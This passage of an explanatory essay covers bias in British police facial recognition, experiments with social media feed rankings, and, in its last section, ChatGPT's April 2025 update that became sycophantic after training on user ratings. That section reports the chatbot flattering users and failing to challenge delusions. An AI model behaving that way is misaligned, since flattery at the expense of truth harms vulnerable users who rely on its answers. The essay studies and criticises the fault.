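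A detective in Florence, Kentucky, allegedly ignored a similar rule. Police there arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his claim that department policy allowed matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such suits. These rulings could make other detectives more careful, since they might have to defend their use of an unchecked match in court.

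### A threshold that British police raised and lowered again

British police can use facial recognition software to search about 19 million custody photographs, and they run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The ministry asked a government laboratory to test the software, which is made by the German company Cognitec, and published the results on 4 December 2025.

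In the test described in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, divided evenly by sex and among Asian, black and white people. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own picture was in the database, and in 3,914 it was not, so any match was false. The table shows the results at different thresholds.

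| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches | False match, black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

A false match hurts a stranger in the database, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. The laboratory also estimated who these strangers would be if the probes had the same demographic mix as police arrests. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 9% of the people the software wrongly ranked first.

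The table suggests a simple repair. At 0.90, the software no longer made false matches for any group, and it still found more than 90% of the people it should have. A smaller gap opened in the correct matches, as can happen when a system is made fairer on one measure. The software found 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of black volunteers.

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered them to raise the threshold enough to reduce the bias significantly. It reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, which at 25,000 searches a month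 is about 10,500 fewer searches with a lead.

In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, but the police forces lost three-quarters of their leads. Many of the lost leads may have been false. Street photographs are also much worse than the volunteers' pictures, so a high threshold would discard more true matches in practice than in the test. Weighing these explanations requires knowing how many leads at each threshold pointed to the right person, which the council's documents, as reported, do not give.

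The real database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test. At a threshold of 0.85, one test search in 500 returned a false match. If false matches rise in proportion to the size of the database, about one real search in five would return a false match at that threshold.

The Home Office and the police council refused to reveal the current threshold. But the Home Office said that, at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches where that was possible. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or below came close to that figure.

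The police had a working fix but rejected it because it made them miss leads. A missed lead can leave a crime unsolved, and the force has to explain that to the victim. A false lead takes up some police time, but most of the burden falls on a stranger who may not even know why an officer is asking questions. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of facial recognition, said the reversal raised the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases", Wilding and Boffey report.

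The forces' best defense is that officers check every match. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigator reviews the result, and both are supposed to look for other evidence. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knew how many people they had questioned by mistake. If the checks work, a low threshold mainly means officers have more faces to rule out.

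### The inspection and the new software

The Home Office responded to the bias findings with reissued training, an inspection of how forces used the tool, and new software. The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said nobody had told the ICO about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the regulator's audits found weaker compliance in searches after a crime than in live use of cameras on the street.

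The inspectors reported in November 2026, and their findings weaken the case for relying on officers' checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the Guardian's account. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew but did not always make enough enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on a match. Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

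Even a careful officer may not catch the software's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software often compares faces better than people do and tends to fail on the difficult cases, where people are likely to fail too. A human check works best when it includes evidence other than the face.

The replacement software may remove much of the conflict between producing leads and treating people fairly. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and database. Over a wide range of thresholds, the new program found every person it should have and made no false matches. Even with the threshold set low enough to produce false matches in 5% of searches, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups, only a lower rate for people over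 41.

This test again used good photographs and a small database, so it doesn't establish how the program will perform on a blurred face among 19 million. The Home Office planned to test the program in operation in early 2026. In November the inspectors still found that the software in use was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

British police could also have had better software sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes newer Cognitec versions that had reduced false matches for West African women over 65, the group with the most errors, but the Home Office had kept an older version. A police database can go years without an improvement that its supplier already sells, whereas Waymo's cars receive the company's updates within weeks.

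### Faster identification and wider use

Police value facial recognition mainly for its speed. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying someone typically took minutes with the technology and about 14 days without it. Forces also use it to identify missing people and the dead. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits it with helping police catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year. Officers and witnesses who identify people from camera stills without it also sometimes pick the wrong person.

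Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025) that the technology is too dangerous for police to use, whether or not it is fully accurate. No change to the software could meet that objection, because a program that recognizes everyone correctly is also better at tracking people who have done nothing wrong.

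Critics also expect greater accuracy to widen the technology's use. London's police reported one false alert from cameras in Croydon that scanned almost half a million faces. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the police published this figure while they and ministers were seeking to use the technology more, and that the force had not released the full evaluation.

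The record of database searches fits the critics' prediction. British police ran 3,360 searches in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. They upgraded the software in 2021, and Home Office tests the next year found seven times as many correct matches. By 2024 they were running more than 250,000 searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The government was also pressing forces to search more, so the upgrade was not the only reason for the increase. But with 12 times as many searches, there will have been more false leads unless each search became at least 12 times less likely to produce one.

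The government now plans to pass a law governing the technology and create an independent body that can enforce standards, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). This body could require forces to disclose their threshold and report how many leads turn out to be wrong. It could also stop them from lowering the threshold again just to get more leads.

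## Social media feeds: what changing the ranking does

British police abandoned a stricter facial recognition threshold because it gave them fewer leads. Social media companies face a similar choice about how to rank posts, because a less harmful ranking may hold people's attention for less time. Researchers have tested alternative rankings on tens of thousands of real users. Most of these studies measured political hostility, so they provide little evidence about other harms, such as teenagers losing sleep.

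### How a feed ranks posts

A feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted responses, for example

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × P(comment)

where each P is the probability of a response and each w is its weight. The post with the highest score goes to the top.

Suppose the software has three posts to show a woman named Nadia. The table gives the software's predictions and each post's score under two sets of weights for likes, shares and comments.

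| Post | P(like) | P(share) | P(comment) | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 5, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe video | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Cousin's graduation photo | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.70 |
| Insult to another party's voters | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 2.65 |

The new weights reverse the order. The cousin's photo now ranks above the recipe, as a company hoping to bring relatives together would want. But the insult moves from last to first, because people also comment when they are angry. This can happen even if the predictions are perfectly accurate, because a comment is only a proxy for a worthwhile conversation, as a thumbs-up is for a helpful answer from a chatbot.

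Staff could correct this by subtracting a penalty from hostile posts. A penalty of 2 points would cut the insult's score to 0.65 and put it last again, with the cousin's photo first. The company would need software that recognizes hostility, and somebody would have to decide what counts as hostile.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook began to favor posts that prompted what it called "meaningful social interactions". The stated aim was to make the feed more about connecting with people and less about consuming media alone (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that posts from brands and publishers did less for users' well-being (Columbia Journalism Review, 2021). He also expected some measures of engagement to fall (HotHardware, *Facebook Rethinks News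 Feed To Prioritize Interactions With Friends And Family*). Facebook also had a commercial motive, because comments, likes and shares had been declining through 2017 (Newser, *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*).

The details became public through internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, took when she left. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that a like earned a post 1 point, a simple reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30. These are the weights in Nadia's second ranking. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral and that this gave publishers a reason to produce more of them. One BuzzFeed list mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing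 about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers.

After Facebook changed how it ranked posts, its researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts toward outrage, and staff warned that the change was making content on the platform angrier. A new ranking therefore reorders existing posts and, over time, changes what people write.

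Staff proposed corrections, including removing the extra credit that the score gave to posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for posts about health and civic matters in the spring of 2020, which reduced the spread of false content. When staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg judged it by the same measure that had caused the problem. According to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quoted, he was open to a test but would not launch the change if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions.

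An earlier proposal would have reduced the influence of extremely active users, who tended to favor more partisan posts. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), Zuckerberg approved it but cut its strength by 80%. Executives objected mainly that it might be unfair to harmless enthusiasts, so lost engagement does not explain every refusal.

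Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before the company existed. American partisanship had been growing for that long, but this doesn't address the narrower charge that the new weights made the content in the feed angrier. A Facebook engineering executive said that people will find ways to exploit any ranking, and that the company had a team to limit the damage.

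When ranking posts, Facebook once gave an angry emoji five times the weight of a like. In September 2020 it cut that weight to zero. The Washington Post reported a year later that company data scientists then found that users were seeing less misinformation and graphic violence, with no drop in their activity.

### Switching the ranking off

Critics of engagement ranking often propose a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month test of one around the 2020 presidential election. Academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, recruited more than 20,000 users each of Facebook and Instagram and gave a random group on each platform the chronological feed.

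Switching to a chronological feed greatly changed what people saw, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43%, but content from untrustworthy sources, normally 2.6% of the feed, rose by 68.8%. Participants with the usual ranking spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the switch cut their time by about a fifth. Some of that time moved to other platforms. Over the whole study, the chronological group spent about two extra hours on TikTok and nearly six on YouTube, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

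Guess and his colleagues found no measurable change in political attitudes, including affective polarization, which is how much more coldly people feel toward the other party than toward their own. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. It had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization.

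The findings support less than Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, claimed when he said they added to evidence that key features of its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarization (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The chronological feed contained fewer insults but more political and untrustworthy posts, so two opposite effects may have canceled out. Haugen objected that Meta had put emergency election measures in place by the fall of 2020, which would have made its normal ranking look milder than usual. Joshua Tucker, one of the project's leaders, pointed out that a three-month change cannot show what the world would have been like without a decade or more of social media.

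The experiment also left everyone else's feed unchanged, so participants' friends and the publishers they followed kept writing for an audience selected by engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, say the study could not capture how changing the ranking would affect what people write, which is the effect that worried Peretti.

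### Influence that outlasts the algorithm

Haugen also objected that many users had by then joined huge groups, whose posts would fill a chronological feed too. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues later found evidence of a similar process on X, formerly Twitter, in an experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They ran it in the summer of 2023 without the company's cooperation, paying American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, assigned at random. Of those users, 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects both of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

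| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of switching on were all statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Neither switch changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

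Gauthier and his colleagues traced the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began following them. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so these users saw the activists' posts on either feed. For people who had started on the chronological feed, seven weeks with the algorithm led to 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed. This could also explain why Guess and his colleagues saw no change in attitudes when they switched the algorithm off.

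The evidence for persistence is indirect, because nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers compared people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had kept the default. They adjusted for differences such as age and education, but people who seek out a different setting may also react differently to what they see. The group that tested switching the algorithm on was also fairly small, at about 1,200 people. Readers will disagree about whether a shift toward conservative views is a harm. An algorithm that favored liberal activists could presumably have a similar lasting effect in the other direction.

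If the explanation is right, removing the cause is not enough, just as the race-free kidney formula could not by itself restore lost waiting time. As a counterpart to the waiting-time credits, a platform could list the accounts a user followed because of its recommendations and ask which to keep. None of the feed experiments tested this.

### Moving hostile posts down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a study, published by *Science* in 2025, that kept X's ranking but moved one kind of post. A chronological feed, by contrast, removes the ranking. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared on screen. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan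 violence. The extension could move any post that expressed at least four of them.

The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three were a baseline. One part, with 727 people, tested moving hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. Participants whose feeds were changed then rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree "feeling thermometer" than a control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other part, with 529 people, adding hostile posts made the ratings 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compared each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes.

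The lower end of the first interval is close to zero, so that result alone would be fragile. It is much more convincing because the opposite change produced the opposite result. However, both measurements came only a day after the experiment ended, and by then a drop in anger that people had reported while scrolling had disappeared.

Piccardi and his colleagues found no significant change in engagement, which suggests that a platform could rank posts the same way at little cost. However, people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group (38% lower), and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96% (16% lower). These differences may be due to chance in a study of this size, but a company that earns its money from engagement would want a larger test before adopting the change.

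Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds for its users, so researchers could test feeds there without an extension. Brady and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 2,000 American partisans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election (*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*). Compared with a chronological feed, one that ranked by engagement increased moral outrage by nearly 80% after the election, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. The third feed limited toxic posts and the reach of the most prolific users. People enjoyed it at least as much, but it did not significantly reduce their hostility.

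### Five rankings on three platforms

For the largest of the independent tests, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition in which researchers submitted new ranking methods and expert judges assessed them. They then tested three of the entries along with two methods of their own. Their browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The final sample was 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' normal rankings.

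| Ranking | What it did | People | Effect on polarization index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | 1,312 | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | 1,400 | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | 1,391 | Not significant |
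| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | 1,433 | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | 1,444 | −0.044 standard deviations |

All five effects pointed toward less polarization, but the study was too small to establish that any one ranking was better than another. Taken together, the rankings lowered the polarization index by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 49th percentile. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because participants rated their own party less warmly.

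Participants spent only 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and his colleagues don't know why X differed. They conclude that platforms may not have found the best balance between profit and social good, so some changes could improve one without hurting the other.

Users reported a slightly worse experience, by 0.038 standard deviations. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings accounted for most of the decline, perhaps because news is often unpleasant and these rankings displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how many others supported it.

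The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings did nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one of the ten would be significant at the 5% level. The fall in polarization was significant only at that level, so it would be weak evidence by itself. It is more believable because Piccardi and his colleagues found an effect of similar size.

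Stray's team expects a larger effect if a platform adopts such a ranking, because the extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Creators would also have a reason to write more constructive posts once the ranking rewarded them. The point about phones is sound, but the prediction about creators is less certain. In 2018 Facebook also expected its new score to reward better conversations, and publishers learned to raise their scores by provoking arguments. A ranking that rewards compassion and reasoning could be exploited too, since a post can show every sign of them that a classifier detects without being honest.

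*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment with the same infrastructure that found a more serious drawback. For six weeks, the researchers hid toxic posts and comments from a random group among 664 users. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen posts had no such effect. The treated group also felt lonelier, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds had a larger share of posts from peers. The researchers therefore suggest that hiding a friend's angry post also hides what the friend is doing and thinking.

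The sample was small, and Stray's much larger study found no effect on well-being from moving or replacing posts. But a platform that hid toxic posts for everyone could make some users worse off while protecting others, such as the people those posts attack. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his colleagues suggest labeling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them.

### What simulated users can show

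Researchers can't rebuild a major platform, so some simulate one. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 artificial users with personalities based on respondents to an American election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, they used a language model to choose one user's next post, repost or follow.

The artificial network soon resembled a real one. Only about 8% of follows crossed party lines, 10% of posts received 90% of reposts, and the more partisan users had slightly more followers. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, in stronger forms than a company would plausibly adopt:

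- Chronological order spread attention much more evenly, but it strengthened the link between extreme views and influence.
- Favoring posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened that link and raised cross-party follows to about 13%, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- Reducing the reach of the most reposted content made attention somewhat more equal and did little else.
- Showing users more posts from the other party had little effect, because they went on engaging with their own side.
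- Hiding follower and repost counts led users to follow and repost more, without making the network less partisan.
- Hiding users' biographies also left partisanship largely unchanged.

Larooij and Törnberg concluded that the problems may lie in the basic structure of social media, where people repost what provokes them and gain followers when others repost their posts. In their basic model, half of each user's feed consisted of popular posts from strangers, selected by how often others had reposted them, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The model therefore cannot show what would happen without such ranking, although they describe the problems as arising without recommendation algorithms.

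A simulation like this can test changes that no company would allow. It can also show that a few simple rules are enough to produce a pattern, but not that real people follow those rules. A language model that plays a Republican or a Democrat draws on what people have written about partisans, so it may exaggerate how predictable they are. The simulation also left out boredom, closing the app, loneliness and earning money from posts. The study is best read as a warning that improving one measure can worsen another, which the experiments with real people confirm.

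### The ranking, the network and the business

One explanation is that the ranking causes the harm. The experiments by Brady and Piccardi support this, since changing only the order or selection of posts affected how much outrage people saw and how they felt about the other party. But removing nine-tenths of hostile posts for a week warmed people's feelings toward the other party by only about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale, so most of their hostility must have other sources or be slow to fade.

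Another explanation for the harm is the network of accounts that people choose to follow, along with the business of selling their attention to advertisers. The network does matter, but Gauthier's results suggest that ranking influences whom people follow, so the effects of the network and the ranking are hard to separate. The results also suggest that a ranking will do more good if a platform introduces it before people have chosen whom to follow.

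Business interests matter most when a company decides which repairs to keep. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, sees the link between problematic posts and engagement as a powerful reason for platforms not to act. Zuckerberg's condition for the 2020 correction fits that view, as does Meta's loss of a fifth of users' time under a chronological feed. But repairs don't always conflict with business interests. Piccardi and his colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than milder political ones, and dropping the angry emoji from Facebook's score apparently did the company no harm. A company could make many such changes without losing money, but it has little reason to look for them, and it can reverse them whenever it likes.

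Warzel, in *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us*, argued that Facebook produces bad results however it adjusts its ranking formula. Before 2018 the formula favored low-quality videos and articles that people consumed passively and that left them feeling worse, and afterward it favored arguments. This history is good evidence against relying on any single measure of engagement, but weaker evidence against ranking posts based on what they contain. Outsiders have tested that approach, but large platforms mostly have not.

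### Whether platforms have adopted the changes

No major platform appears to have adopted the rankings that reduced polarization in these experiments. X uses a related idea to select the fact-checking notes it attaches to posts, but not to order the feed. A note appears only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta began reducing political content in 2021, partly by giving less weight to predicted comments and shares. In January 2025 it announced that it would bring that content back, calling its earlier approach too blunt.

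So far, laws have more often required platforms to offer a choice of feed than to improve the default. The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. People have to find that option and keep using it, and three-quarters of Gauthier's participants on X had stayed with the algorithmic default. The trials over social media addiction may put more pressure on platforms to change their defaults.

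Members of Stray's team are building GreenEarth, an open-source system described in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. It will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose or create feeds of this kind. GreenEarth does not need a large company's permission, but it will reach only the people who choose to use it, and they may not be the ones most hostile to the other party.

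## ChatGPT and vulnerable users: flattery, dependence and successive repairs

Facebook gave comments heavy weight and got more arguments. OpenAI made a similar mistake in April 2025, when it began training ChatGPT partly on users' ratings and the chatbot started flattering them. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. OpenAI withdrew that version within days. It has since kept changing ChatGPT to make it safer for people in distress, and some users have opposed the changes.

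### How the April 2025 update became sycophantic

During training, OpenAI scores each of the model's replies with several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

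An invented example shows how a small change in weights can have this effect. A man asks whether he should quit his job to sell umbrellas for dogs. The primary signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give the frank reply 4 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings count for 30% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 6.8 to 6.2. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 6.6 to 6.4, and training then pushes the model toward flattery in similar conversations.

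OpenAI had several chances to catch the fault before release. The results of its automated tests of mathematics, coding and general behavior looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Its safety tests focused on malicious use, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. Flattery mainly endangers users who mean no harm, so tests for misuse were likely to miss it.

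In an A/B test, the company also gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their responses with those of other users. The users who tried the new version liked it, but some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released it.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a more critical account. It reports that engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. The version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees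 told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI knew about the problem and underestimated it, and a new test would help only if managers were willing to delay a popular release because of its result.

### A rollback to a milder version of the fault

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained that the model praised them absurdly, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night its staff changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

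The speed of this repair supports the case for redesign. One company controlled every copy of the model, had kept an older version, and could switch hundreds of millions of people back to it in a day. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a release over behavior or personality problems even when user tests looked good.

But the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The same training shapes a model's abilities and its manner, so the company could not simply keep the March version's coding ability and remove its flattery. Experts told Fortune (2025) that small interventions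 might help, but a full solution would require bigger changes to how companies develop and train models.

### Replacing GPT-4o, and bringing it back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusional beliefs. Shortly before, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). The company removed the older models from ChatGPT with no transition period, even from conversations already under way.

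Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted one who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others missed using it for fiction and roleplay. On 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers, and by 12 August every paying user could select it again.

Most people use whichever model ChatGPT gives them, so the safer default still reached most users, but those most attached to GPT-4o could now pay to return to it. They probably included some of the users the change was meant to protect, along with many who just liked the model's style. Removing GPT-4o overnight was also risky for people who relied on it for support.

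OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it on a given day, and that newer models offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets outside software use a model directly. Some users began building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). This is displacement, though nobody seems to have counted how many people moved or checked whether any came to harm. A homemade version may lack the crisis messages and monitoring that ChatGPT has added.

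### Alerts, age checks and a model trained for distress

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This is a serious weakness because people in crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours.

Parental controls followed on 29 September. When a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the teenager gets stricter content limits, and the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. If the software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and contact the parent when they see signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) warned that the protections could be bypassed. They also depend on the family's cooperation, since the teenager has to agree to the link and can later undo it, although the parent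 is told.

On 3 October OpenAI changed the default model itself, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI wanted the model to recognize distress, calm the conversation, avoid endorsing delusions and direct people to help. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. The company also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.

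On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults an optional alert. A user can name a friend, relative or caregiver whom the company may notify if its software and reviewers detect a serious risk (OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026)). Users have to sign up before a crisis, so the alert will miss anyone who never expects to have one.

### Small percentages of a very large number

In late October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users show signs of serious distress in a week. The table lists its rates, along with numbers of people that assume 800 million weekly users, the figure Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that November. The last column gives OpenAI's estimate of how much less often its updated model fell short of its standards in recent real conversations.

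| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Fall in bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | about 80% |

Some people fall into more than one category, so the total is between 1.2 million and 3 million people a week. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. At the same rates, about 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning.

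These figures count people who show signs of distress, whatever the cause. Many would have been unwell without ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful. Because the signs are so rare, even a small error rate can distort the estimates. A detector that wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 unaffected users would add about 400,000 people to the count. OpenAI acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and warned that the estimates could change materially. But mental health professionals told the Times that the company might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

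It is harder to estimate how many people the claimed improvement helped, because OpenAI published the percentage fall in bad replies in real conversations but not the starting rate. If 10% of the 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning had received a bad reply in a given week, a 65% fall would reduce their number from 120,000 to 42,000. That would be a large improvement, but many people would still receive bad replies.

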